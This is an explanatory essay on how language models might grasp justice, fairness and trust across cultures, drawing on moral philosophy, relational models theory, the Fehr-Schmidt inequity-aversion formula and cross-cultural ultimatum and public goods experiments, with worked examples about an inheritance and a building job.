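# How AI models could understand justice, fairness and trust across cultures and recognise them in human interactions

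## What it means for a model to understand a moral concept

People use the concepts of justice, fairness and trust to judge how others treat them and to decide whom they can rely on. Every society has something close to each of these concepts, but people disagree about what they require, such as whether children should inherit equally, whether a manager may favour a cousin, or whether a handshake is enough to secure a loan. Philosophers have argued about justice since antiquity. More recently, psychologists, economists and anthropologists have tried to measure how judgments about it vary between societies.

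A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a computer system that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can produce text of its own. In training, the system repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage and adjusts its internal settings when the prediction is off. Further training then shapes how it replies to people. Developers do not normally program in a definition of "fair", so whatever grasp a model has of the concept comes mostly from the way people write. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that models can acquire moral abstractions in this way without explicit moral teaching, though the results can be brittle.

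People ask AI models about wills, wages and quarrels, so a precise definition of "understanding" a moral concept is useful. Here, the word can refer to what a model can do with the concept, in which situations, and for what reasons. This definition leaves open whether the model has any inner life.

### Why "fair" is harder than "triangle"

A triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and that definition settles every case. Chairs have no definition as tidy, but they share a look and a use, and a machine could learn to sort most of them from enough photographs. Fairness can't be seen in a photograph. For example, three sisters sell their late mother's flat and divide the money equally. Ruth, the eldest, gave up two years of work to nurse their mother. Ana has lost her job and has two children to support. Lena earns well and lives abroad. The bank records would show three identical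 transfers whether or not the split was fair.

Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024), in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, trace this kind of difficulty to the nature of social constructs, which exist because people perceive them to exist. Whether someone is a friend or a stranger, for example, depends on how people see each other, not on anyone's physical properties. Trust is also a social construct. If Ruth held the sale money in her own account for a month and neither sister asked for a receipt, they may have trusted her, been indifferent, or wanted to avoid a row.

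People also dispute "fair" in a way that they do not dispute "triangle". If Ana calls the split unfair and Lena calls it fair, checking the figures again will not end the argument. Calling something fair or unfair usually means taking a stand as well as classifying it. Ana is complaining about the split and giving her sisters a reason to do something about it.

### Thick concepts

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. The label comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), whose examples include coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. Williams calls such concepts "world-guided" because people can apply them rightly or wrongly, and those who have learned one can agree on whether it fits a new case. He also calls them "action-guiding" because they often give somebody a reason to act when they apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's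 *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses "selfish" as an illustration. Calling an act selfish criticises it and also says that the person put herself ahead of others to some significant degree. Thin concepts, such as good, wrong and ought, evaluate with little or no description.

"Fair" and "just" do not fit neatly into this scheme. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Samuel Scheffler found both words hard to class as either thick or thin, and Williams later agreed that thickness comes in degrees and that an important group of concepts lies in between. The encyclopedia also describes an analysis by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka that helps to explain why. On their account, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has certain properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good, but the analysis does not specify those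 properties. Someone who hears that the sisters' split was fair therefore cannot tell whether Ruth got a third or a half, though they could infer something about what happened from hearing that an act was selfish.

Trust is different again, because saying "Ana trusts Ruth" may simply report Ana's state of mind, while saying "Ruth is trustworthy" praises Ruth. People tend to make a moral evaluation when they ask whether Ruth deserved the trust or betrayed it.

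Thick concepts are also local to some degree. In *Thickness and Theory*, a reply to Williams, Scanlon (2003) holds that the richer content of concepts such as honour and betrayal reflects the character of particular social worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two societies might understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it, and some societies might have no such concept at all. This matters from the outset for a model that learns from text, because it encounters "fair" as the people who wrote the text use it.

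### One concept, several conceptions

People disagree about how to fill the gap in Elstein and Hurka's analysis, and political philosophy has a standard way of describing that disagreement. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) followed the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing the concept of justice from conceptions of it. Rawls argued that people who disagree about justice can still agree that institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims to the advantages of social life. They can all accept this because it leaves each of them to interpret "arbitrary" and "proper". They share this concept of justice but can hold different conceptions of it, each a view of which differences between people are relevant and which division is appropriate.

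Rawls was writing about the major institutions of a society, but the distinction also applies to the flat. All three sisters may accept that a fair split gives each her due and ignores irrelevant differences. Ruth thinks two years of nursing are relevant, Ana thinks need is, and Lena thinks only being a daughter matters. Rawls concedes that the distinction "settles no important questions", and it does not settle how the sisters should divide the money. But it helps anyone examining a model to separate two failures that could otherwise look alike. A model might repeat that fairness means giving people their due but fail to identify what Ruth and Ana disagree about. Or it might apply equal shares everywhere, mistaking one conception of fairness for the meaning of the word.

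Some disagreements of this kind may never end. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, W. B. Gallie (1956) compared two disputes about a picture. If two people disagree over whether it is in oil or tempera, they agree on what the terms mean and can examine the paint. If they disagree over whether it is a work of art, they may well disagree over the proper use of "work of art". Gallie called a concept essentially contested when its proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about its proper use, which people nevertheless sustain with respectable arguments and evidence.

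Gallie set out five conditions. The concept must credit somebody or something with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts in different orders of importance, and the achievement must be open to change in unpredictable ways. Finally, each party must recognise that others contest its use of the word, and must have some understanding of their criteria. He illustrated these conditions with an imaginary bowling championship that has no points or judges, in which "the champions" are the side that plays best. One team specialises in speed and another in direction. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions, knowing that the others do the same.

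Gallie argues that the concept of social justice has two rival descriptions. One is based on merit, so that people receive what they have earned. The other is based on co-operation, so that everyone who joins in has the means of a worthwhile life. He observes that adults teach children both, sometimes encouraging them to show their worth and sometimes to help the family. He does not extend his idea of essentially contested concepts to all of morality. He thinks the central concepts of ethics appear in everyday use to have a single description that everyone acknowledges, and trust is not among the four examples he works through (art, democracy, social justice and membership of a religion). Applying the idea to everyday fairness goes slightly beyond his text, and applying it to trust goes further.

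Gallie himself raises the objection that the parties may be using one word for two concepts. In that case a good dictionary would settle the dispute, and a model would need only two entries for "fair". He answers that the dispute is genuine if all sides trace their use back to an exemplar whose authority they all acknowledge, and if it is at least plausible that their competition sustains or improves on the original achievement. This seems reasonable within one family or one legal tradition. It is less secure between societies with separate histories, though Gallie was willing to count independent but sufficiently similar traditions as an exemplar for democracy. A model therefore needs to check case by case whether "fair" and its nearest equivalent in another language express one concept or two, rather than assume a perfect match.

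### Attributing a standard and endorsing it

A model can truthfully say "Ruth's neighbours count an equal split as unfair to the daughter who did the nursing" without taking a position on the split, because the sentence attributes a standard to a group. "An equal split is unfair to the daughter who did the nursing" endorses the standard. The sentences differ by a few words at the front, which people often drop in ordinary speech, so a remark such as "you can't give the eldest the same as the others there" could be a report of local opinion or a piece of advice.

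Williams explains how the separation is possible by imagining an observer living among people who use a thick concept, F, that the observer does not share. The observer can report how they use F, predict what they will say about a new case and even join in their discussions, but he speaks of "what they call F" and never calls anything F himself. Williams compares this to school slang. If only members of a school may call a certain building "Weeds", an outsider cannot properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but can say that Smith said so and that what Smith said is true. Attribution therefore has right and wrong answers of its own. A neighbour who does not know that Ruth had a salary for the nursing may misapply the neighbourhood's standard, and a careful outsider could notice the mistake.

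Williams thought that an outsider could not understand a moral concept without at least grasping its point in imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument by John McDowell, that someone completely outside the sexual morality behind "chaste" could not predict which new cases insiders would call chaste. R. M. Hare disagreed, holding that an outsider could do this by comparing new cases with old ones and going by the similarities. Whether a language model can learn such a concept from examples alone depends partly on who is right.

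Scanlon distinguishes between reasons for applying a thick concept in a particular way and reasons for using the concept at all, and he points out that some concepts presuppose racist views. A model could learn to predict exactly how people use a word for such a concept, but that would not be a reason to let the word guide its advice.

### Four abilities

These distinctions suggest checking a model for at least four abilities shared by people who understand fairness or trust in the practical sense.

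- State what different people mean by the concept. Asked about the flat, a model should be able to explain why Ruth, Ana and Lena favour different splits, in terms that each of them would recognise as her own view. Gallie's last condition makes this part of using a contested concept properly, and not an optional extra.
- Notice the concept in an interaction where nobody names it. When the sisters do not ask for a receipt, or when Ruth goes quiet as the talk turns to the hospital years, trust or fairness may be at issue though neither word comes up. Registering that something moral is going on does not get very far; *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) grants that models detect moral content broadly and adds that "detection is a low bar". It takes more to see that Ruth feels her effort has gone unrewarded, as opposed to feeling that somebody broke a promise.
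- Judge whose standard is in play. Ana may say "that's not how we do things", and "we" could mean the family, the village or people of her generation. She may want to know what her aunts will think, or she may want an opinion.
- Give verdicts for the relevant reasons. If a model calls the split unfair because of the nursing, its verdict should change when the nursing drops out of the story and stay put when only the sisters' names change. Researchers call this moral competence, as against merely giving acceptable answers.

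A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might write an excellent essay on rival views of inheritance and then help Ruth with a letter without recognising that the letter is a complaint. Or it might recognise the complaint but judge it by a standard that nobody in the family holds. A good score on one ability is weak evidence about the others, so it makes sense to test them separately.

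### Open-domain interaction

The simplest way to test a model is to give it a scenario and a fixed list of answers. For example, the model might read that three sisters inherited a flat, that one of them had nursed their mother, and that they split the money equally. It then has to say whether this is fair, unfair or neither. Whoever wrote the question has already chosen which facts to include, named fairness as the issue and limited the answers to three, so the model has less to work out for itself.

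An open-domain interaction is a conversation that can turn to any subject at any point, with no scenario, question or moral issue fixed in advance. The multiple-choice scenario fixes all three, and in goal-oriented dialogue, such as booking a train ticket, both sides know what the exchange is for. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot only to shorten a long email to her sisters about collecting the furniture. Halfway down she has written, "I suppose two years doesn't count for much." The model has to recognise that the line is a grievance, work out what standard lies behind it, and then cut the line, keep it or ask her about it. There is no answer key, and a sensible person might do any of the three.

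Researchers' test material tends to leave out what makes such a case hard. Mathur and colleagues found 3,257 papers on socially intelligent AI from 1979 to 2023 and examined a representative selection. They reported much progress on static data, synthetic data and laboratory interactions, all of which can strip away the context and ambiguity of social life. They also found that researchers had concentrated on split-second signals and short encounters, and had studied far less of what unfolds over days or years. Trust depends heavily on what happens over years, so whether it meant anything that Ruth's sisters never asked for a receipt depends on how she has handled money since they were girls. A one-paragraph test scenario has no room for that history.

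## Defining justice, fairness and trust by rules and by examples

When Ruth writes that two years "doesn't count for much", she may be complaining about her share of the flat, about how the sisters agreed on it, or about how they have treated her since. To tell these complaints apart, a model needs some account of each. Its developers can write down rules, such as paying people in proportion to their work, or supply many examples and let the model find what they have in common. Social scientists have produced many such rules, but philosophers disagree about whether examples can handle the cases the rules don't cover.

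### Four kinds of justice

Distributive justice concerns who gets how much of something, such as money, work or praise. Procedural justice concerns how people make a decision, whatever they decide. Retributive justice concerns the response to wrongdoing, including whether anyone deserves punishment and how much. Interpersonal justice concerns how people treat each other in the process, for instance whether they are polite and honest and give their reasons.

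A person can be satisfied with one aspect of their treatment and feel wronged by another. An employee may get exactly the pay rise she wanted and still resent hearing about it from a colleague. Disputes also involve several kinds of justice at once. *Social Justice*, an encyclopedia article, notes that people usually debate both what each person is due and which principles and procedures should decide it.

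The psychologist Gerald Leventhal, in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980), proposed six criteria for a fair procedure: it should treat different people consistently, keep the decision-maker's own interests out, use accurate information, allow for correction, take account of everyone it affects and respect ordinary ethical standards. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag, in *Interactional Justice* (1986), argued that people judge how they are treated during a decision separately from the procedure itself. A manager who follows every step in the handbook may still seem unfair if they are rude or evasive.

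### Rules for sharing things out

The social psychologist Morton Deutsch gave the standard short list of distribution rules in *Equity, Equality, and Need* (1975). Under equity, people receive in proportion to what they contribute; under equality, everyone receives the same; and under need, those who lack most receive most. Deutsch expected people to favour equity when they mainly want to produce something, equality when they want to stay on good terms, and need when they want to look after one another. Many groups also divide by rank, so that a chief or an eldest brother gets more.

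Two people can agree on a rule for dividing something and still disagree about what it requires, because someone has to fill in the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* points out that distributive principles differ in what is shared, who counts as a recipient and the basis for the shares. An equal inheritance might mean the same sum for each child or the same for each household. Pay in proportion to contribution depends on whether contribution means hours, output or finding the customer.

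### Which rule suits which relationship

Most people use several of these rules in a single day. A woman may cook for her children without counting the portions, take her turn driving colleagues to work, and then bill a client by the hour. The anthropologist Alan Page Fiske explains this switching by people's relationships with one another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory*, he first combined ideas about norms from Max Weber, Jean Piaget and Paul Ricoeur, then explored them among the Moose people of Burkina Faso. In *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality*, Fiske (1992) proposed that people in all cultures build most of their social life from four "relational models", shared patterns for how to deal with one another.

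In communal sharing, people treat everyone in the group as equivalent for the purpose at hand. They take what they need and give what they can, without keeping count. Guests share a punch bowl this way, and a couple may share a bank account this way. Anyone who belongs to the group is entitled to a share. Researchers on social justice call this distribution by need.

In authority ranking, people attend to who stands above whom. Those higher up get more and better things, and get them sooner, but they also owe those below them protection and generosity. The chief of Fiske's village took coils of rope from him without asking or paying. But a Moose chief who is never generous may lose his followers to another chief.

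In equality matching, people keep things even by taking turns, returning favours and keeping track of who is behind. Fiske gives the example of the rotating credit association, in which each member pays the same amount at every meeting and a different member takes the whole pot each time. By the end of a full round, everyone has received as much as they paid in.

Market pricing covers wages, rents, interest and anything else people work out as a rate. It works by proportion, so a partner who put up a third of the capital expects a third of the profit.

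Fiske defines the differences precisely by matching each relationship to a type of measurement scale. Communal sharing needs only categories, since a person is either in the group or out of it. Authority ranking needs an order, but the distance between two ranks has no meaning. Equality matching needs addition and subtraction, because people want to know how many lifts to work they owe. Market pricing adds multiplication and division, so people can compare ratios. A fact that matters in one relationship can therefore be meaningless in another. If a member of a rotating credit association asked for interest because she had waited longest for the pot, she would be treating an equality-matching arrangement as a market one, and the others might well take offence.

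The same four patterns also shape how people make decisions and punish wrongdoing. Groups that share communally look for consensus. Under authority ranking, the person at the top decides or delegates. People who match as equals vote, take turns or draw lots. Matching equals may punish by demanding an eye for an eye, while a communal group may hold every member responsible for what one of them did. In a ranked relationship, a superior may be allowed to strike a subordinate when the reverse would be a terrible crime. Rai and Fiske (2011), in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, turned the four patterns into moral motives called unity, hierarchy, equality and proportionality, and used them to explain why people can disagree sincerely about right and wrong.

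Fiske (2025) describes how people convey each of these relationships: by treating bodies as equivalent, by using dimensions that stand for rank, by matching things one for one, and by using abstract symbols for proportions. These signs could help someone recognise the relationships in a written conversation. For example, "we all ate from the same pot" might suggest communal sharing, and "that's four times you've asked me" might suggest equality matching.

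Fiske cited his fieldwork and 19 experimental studies with subjects from five cultures as evidence for the theory, but he conceded that data precise enough to confirm the mathematical structures were "virtually never available". Cultures apply the four models by different rules, and most relationships mix two or more of them. Two people may also disagree, usually without saying so, about which model their relationship follows. A language model could use the theory as a shortlist of possibilities, but it would still have to work out from the conversation which of them applied.

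### Trust, reliance and assurance

People who say "I trust her" usually mean that they trust her with something in particular. Ana may trust Ruth with the sale money but not with a secret. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier treated trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with C, something that A values. If a model records only that Ana trusts Ruth, it leaves out what Ana trusts her with, which determines what would count as a betrayal.

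Baier also separated trust from mere reliance. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been late, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to tell them the time. Trusting someone means depending on their good will and accepting that they could do harm. When things go wrong, people tend to feel let down by someone they trusted, but only disappointed if they had merely relied on that person.

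Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Read literally, this might include Kant's neighbours, so it is looser than Baier's account. The definition is most useful when combined with their three grounds for trust: ability in a particular area; benevolence, meaning that the trusted person wishes the truster well; and integrity, meaning that they keep to principles the truster accepts. These grounds can fail separately. Help with the books can make up for a treasurer's poor arithmetic, but it will not restore trust in a treasurer who steals.

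Toshio Yamagishi and Midori Yamagishi, in *Trust and Commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), use "assurance" to describe feeling safe with someone for reasons that have little to do with that person's character. A shopkeeper may give a neighbour credit because she expects him to pay rather than have the whole street hear about an unpaid debt. If she would lend him the same amount in a city where nobody knew either of them, she trusts him. The loan looks the same in both places, so a model that sees only the loan cannot tell trust from assurance.

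### Three cousins and 900

Suppose three cousins earn 900 for a building job. The eldest won the contract and worked one day. The middle cousin worked five days. The youngest worked three and owes 360 for his child's medical treatment. The distribution rules divide the 900 in four different ways.

| Rule | Eldest | Middle | Youngest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Shares by days worked | 100 | 500 | 300 |
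| Need first, then equal shares | 180 | 180 | 540 |
| Half to the eldest, the rest equally | 450 | 225 | 225 |

Under the need rule, the cousins first set aside 360 for the debt and then divide the remaining 540 by three. This is partly communal sharing and partly equality matching. The last row is also a mixture, since the eldest's rank determines his share and the other two split the rest equally. Dividing by days gives no credit for winning the contract, although it seems the most objective method. If the cousins agreed that winning it was worth four days' work, the eldest would be credited with five days and the shares would be about 346, 346 and 208. The eldest could therefore argue for more money while still accepting payment by contribution.

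The client pays the eldest, who announces over supper that everyone will get 300. The middle cousin says, "I see. You decided already." She could be making several complaints, though she does not mention money, fairness or trust.

One disagreement is about the shares. She has earned 60 a day for a week's work, and the eldest has earned 300 for a single day. Dividing the money by days worked would have given her another 200. The eldest may sincerely believe he has been generous, because he is comparing his 300 with the 450 an eldest cousin might expect. They agree on the arithmetic but start from different reference points.

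The word "already" suggests another complaint, about the procedure. The eldest settled the matter before she had a chance to speak. He also stood to gain, since equal shares give him 200 more than shares by days would, and he left no opening for anyone to correct him. By Leventhal's criteria this is a poor procedure, even if the result is defensible. In Fiske's terms, the eldest divided the money by equality matching but made the decision by authority ranking. She might ask why cousins who are equal enough to get the same money did not have an equal say in how to divide it.

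She may also feel that he treated her badly, because he told her the result in front of the family and gave no reason. Explaining the result to her in private could have eased that complaint without changing any of the figures.

She had also trusted him with the payment, and perhaps with her interest in how they divided it. She has no reason to doubt his ability, since he won the contract and can divide by three. She may doubt his benevolence, if he never thought about her week of work, or his integrity, if he has always said that the family talks things over. If she had relied on him only to pass on the cash, she would have little reason to feel betrayed. If she had counted on their grandmother to keep him honest, what she had was closer to assurance than to trust.

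Retributive justice would come up if she refused to join his next job and the family argued about whether her refusal was a fitting response.

These are all only possibilities. In a family where the eldest normally settles such things, "You decided already" might express acceptance, or relief at avoiding an argument. Her tone, the cousins' history and what happens next would help a listener to choose. Suppose the eldest replies, "Fine, take 500," which is another decision made on his own. If she is still upset, the money was probably not the whole problem. If he instead asks what she thinks they should do, and she says that 300 each is fine, her complaint was probably about having no say.

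### A formula for disliking inequality

The economics paper *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) defines one idea of fairness mathematically, to help explain why people in experiments often turn down money when the offer seems unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any positive amount. In experiments, most proposers offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and second players often reject low offers.

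Fehr and Schmidt assume that some people care about their own money but also dislike inequality. They dislike being behind at least as much as they dislike being ahead. For three people, the first person's utility, a measure of how good the outcome is for them, is:

U₁ = x₁ − (α/2) × [max(x₂ − x₁, 0) + max(x₃ − x₁, 0)] − (β/2) × [max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₃, 0)]

Here x₁ is the first person's money, and x₂ and x₃ are what the others get. Each "max" keeps a positive gap and counts a negative one as zero. Alpha (α) sets how much it hurts to be behind, and beta (β) how much it hurts to be ahead. Dividing by 2, the number of other people, keeps inequality from mattering more just because the group is larger. Fehr and Schmidt require beta to be at least 0, below 1 and no greater than alpha. At a beta of 1, a person ahead of one other player would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce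 the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. They set no upper limit on alpha.

If everyone has an alpha of 0.8 and a beta of 0.4, a responder in a two-player ultimatum game over 100 would reject an offer of 30. Accepting would leave her 40 behind the proposer, so her utility would be 30 − 0.8 × 40 = −2, which is worse than the zero she gets by refusing. She would accept 31. This matches the behaviour of many people reasonably well, whereas a purely selfish player would accept both offers.

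If the cousins take equal shares, there are no gaps between them, so each has a utility of 300. If they divide by days, the eldest gets 100 and is 400 behind one cousin and 200 behind the other, so his utility is 100 − 0.4 × 600, or −140. The middle cousin gets 500 and is ahead by a total of 600, so her utility is 500 − 0.2 × 600, or 380. The youngest gets 300 and is 200 behind one cousin and 200 ahead of the other, so his utility is 300 − 80 − 40, or 180. The same calculation for the remaining rules gives the other two rows.

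| Rule | Eldest | Middle | Youngest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Shares by days worked | −140 | 380 | 180 |
| Need first, then equal shares | 36 | 36 | 396 |
| Half to the eldest, the rest equally | 360 | 135 | 135 |

The formula cannot represent the middle cousin's complaint about pay for work done, because it does not include days worked. It gives her a higher figure when they divide by days, 380 against 300, but only because she receives 500 instead of 300. With the same payments, her figure would still be 380 if she had worked one day and the eldest five. The formula even subtracts 120 from her 500 for the discomfort of being ahead, although the extra money is pay for extra work.

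It also cannot represent her complaint about the procedure. An equal split gives everyone 300 whether the eldest announced it, the cousins voted for it or the cousins drew lots. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions matter and discuss a model by the economist Matthew Rabin in which people respond to whether others meant to be kind. They chose not to model intentions explicitly because doing so makes larger groups and markets much harder to analyse.

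This is partly because the formula is being used outside its original setting. Fehr and Schmidt argue that every judgment of fairness needs a reference outcome, and that finding the right one for a given group is an empirical question. They chose equal money as the reference outcome for laboratory games because the players arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and receive their roles at random, none of which is true of the cousins.

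One could try to repair the formula by changing what it compares. If it compared daily pay, dividing by days would count as equal, at 100 a day for each cousin, and equal shares would look very unequal, at 300, 60 and 100 a day. If it compared what each cousin has left once the youngest has paid his debt, meeting the need first would count as equal, at 180 each. So three of the four divisions make something equal, but the cousins disagree about what that should be, and somebody has to decide before the formula can produce a number.

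### Whether examples can do what rules cannot

A developer could keep adding inputs and exceptions to a rule, such as "pay people by the day, unless one of them was injured on the job, unless he was injured because he was drunk". *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) gives the example of breaking a promise, which seems wrong until we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes such exceptions to exceptions as the chief motivation for moral particularism, the view that whether an action is right or wrong depends on how its features combine in context and is not determined by principles.

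If no list of rules is ever complete, an alternative is to show the learner cases. Children and language models seem to learn "fair" this way. Whether this can work for an outsider depends on John McDowell's argument, discussed earlier in connection with "chaste".

McDowell argued against the idea that a concept such as courage splits into two parts, a feature of the world and an attitude towards it. Croom (2010), in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, takes an example from Allan Gibbard. An imaginary people, the Kumi, use the word "gopa" for killing an outsider in the face of danger, and they glory in such acts. On the two-part view, an anthropologist could learn to spot gopa acts without understanding what there is to glory in.

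McDowell argued that the description and the evaluation in a word like "courageous" cannot be separated. If they always could be, an outsider could learn exactly which acts a community would call courageous "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". McDowell thought an outsider could not do this, because the community groups acts together by what it sees as worth admiring. Someone who does not understand that concern has no reason to group the acts in the same way, and might memorise past cases but would misjudge new ones.

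Croom supports this with cases that fit a description of courage but not the concept. Suppose we define courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who wants to read in peace could show both by slapping every crying baby in a hospital ward, but nobody would call him courageous. We could add that the act must not be too foolish or cruel, but Croom replies that judging what counts as too foolish or cruel already requires an evaluative outlook. These cases show that a short description fails, but they are weaker evidence that every description would fail, including one too long for anybody to write down.

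Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that there must be some pattern in the cases a moral word covers. People learn the word from a finite number of cases and then apply it to cases they have never met. If the cases had nothing in common in how they can be described, it is hard to see what people could have learned from them that would guide them in the next one. The three philosophers also appeal to the principle that a word applies to something because of how that thing is. If two jobs had the same workers, days, debts and history, it would make no sense to call the same division fair in one and unfair in the other.

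Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and Predication Supervenience*, defends the opposing view, that the acts a moral concept applies to need have no natural feature in common. He finds no compelling argument against it. The principle about identical cases is compatible with this view. It guarantees the same verdict on two identical jobs, but it doesn't imply that a fair division among cousins and a fair division among strangers share anything except being fair. The argument from learning is harder to avoid, because a learner has to apply the concept to cases unlike those already seen. A follower of McDowell can answer that there is a pattern, but that only someone who understands what the concept is for can see it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, however, need the pattern to be in the descriptive facts themselves.

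If they are right, text contains a pattern for a language model to learn. The pattern need not reduce to a short rule. People recognise a friend's face without being able to state a rule for it, and a trained system can do the same. But a particular set of examples may not reveal the pattern. Suppose that in a hundred stories three people each work three days, earn 900 between them and take 300 each, and everyone calls the result fair. "Equal shares" and "pay by the day" both fit all hundred stories. The two rules give different answers only when people work different numbers of days, as the cousins did when one worked five and another worked one. A hundred more stories with equal days would not help the model tell the rules apart, but a handful with unequal days might.

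If McDowell is right, what such a model can do depends on how much understanding he requires. Croom describes mastery as sharing in a community's perspective, which takes a moral upbringing. If so, a model could imitate people's use of "fair" in familiar cases but should become unreliable in cases that don't resemble them. The words Croom quotes from McDowell are also compatible with a weaker requirement. In them, McDowell rejects the idea that an outsider could manage without even trying to make sense of the insiders' admiration, but an outsider can try to make sense of it without sharing it. Williams's observer, who grasps the point of a concept in imagination but never uses it himself, would meet this weaker requirement.

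A language model also has much more evidence than the outsider in this argument, who has only descriptions of acts and a label for each. In the text it learns from, people often explain why they admire something, make excuses, and reproach each other over money. Someone describing the cousins' supper would probably mention that the middle cousin had worked all week and that nobody asked her, because those facts make sense of her remark. A model that learns from such accounts has evidence about what people care about as well as which divisions they call fair. It may still learn only which explanations usually accompany which verdicts. But because it has more than bare descriptions, McDowell's argument does not rule out success.

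Rules are still useful alongside examples. *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, a study of particularist views, reports that Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, accepts that people can develop a general competence from particular cases. On his account, a principle may emerge from those cases and then serve as a "reminder" of the kind of importance a feature can have. "People who did more of the work may deserve more of the money" would be a useful reminder. It would prompt a model to ask about the days worked before telling the eldest that equal shares are obviously fair, but the model could still conclude that a cousin who broke his leg on the first morning should get his full share.

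## Establishing how the concepts differ between cultures

A model that learns "fair" from stories learns what the storytellers consider fair. Researchers have used three kinds of evidence to find out whether people in other cultures would agree. Economists and anthropologists ask people to play games for real money. Survey researchers put the same questions to large samples in many countries. Linguists study the relevant words, including whether a language has one for "fair".

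In an economic game, researchers observe a choice that costs somebody money, but they have to guess the reason for it, and a single anonymous exchange may resemble nothing in the player's life. Surveys let researchers reach far more people and ask for reasons, though respondents lose no money by giving a high-minded answer, and a question's meaning may change in translation. A language's vocabulary shows which distinctions its speakers have found worth naming. It is a poor guide to what else they care about, because people can care about something without having a single word for it.

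### Dividing money with a stranger

In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. University students most often offer half, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. Fehr and Schmidt's formula helps to explain these choices.

A proposer in the ultimatum game may make a generous offer only to avoid being refused. Suppose a proposer with 100 to divide expects responders to accept 20 six times in ten and to accept 40 every time. Offering 20 earns 0.6 × 80, or 48 on average, and offering 40 earns 60, so even a selfish proposer should offer 40. In the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse, students give away only 20 to 30 per cent on average. Refusals are harder to explain by greed, since the responder gives up money by refusing.

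In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, played the ultimatum game far less generously than students anywhere. To check whether this was a fluke, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The 564 pairs each played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly 60 per cent, and refusals varied just as widely.

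| Group | Average offer | Refusals, all offers | Refusals, offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

In all 15 societies, people played as if they cared about more than their own money. Even so, Tsimane responders accepted every offer, although nearly half were for 30 per cent or less. Hadza responders turned down many low offers.

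The Au and the Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot produce refusals of the higher offers. A responder offered 60 out of 100 is 20 ahead, so accepting is worth 60 − 20β to her. Since β is below 1, this is more than the zero she gets by refusing. Henrich and colleagues point to local custom to explain the refusals. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, and players seem to have worried about this in the game too.

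Average offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more, and where they gained more by working together. Players' age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict how they played. Some samples are tiny, with only ten pairs each for the Kazakhs and the Torguuds of Mongolia. In Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village, the researcher used cigarettes instead of money so that the game would not look like gambling, and he showed responders made-up offers. The gap between the Aché and the Machiguenga is much too wide for these problems to explain, but the exact order of the groups in the middle means little.

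### Punishing the people who give most

Another game, the public goods game, shows how people respond to someone who takes more than their share. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group receives 1.6 in total, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. A player who contributes nothing keeps all 20 tokens and still benefits from what the others put in.

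For *Antisocial punishment across societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran this game with comparable groups in 16 cities. In one version, players could see what the others had contributed and pay to fine them. In some cities people fined only those who had given little, while in others they fined the most generous players just as heavily. Researchers call this antisocial punishment, which Andrews defines in *Who punishes?* as imposing a cost on somebody who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

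The fines made no lasting difference to contributions in Minsk, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk, Muscat, Istanbul, Riyadh and Athens, according to *Anti-social Punishment*, an online summary of the experiment. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law.

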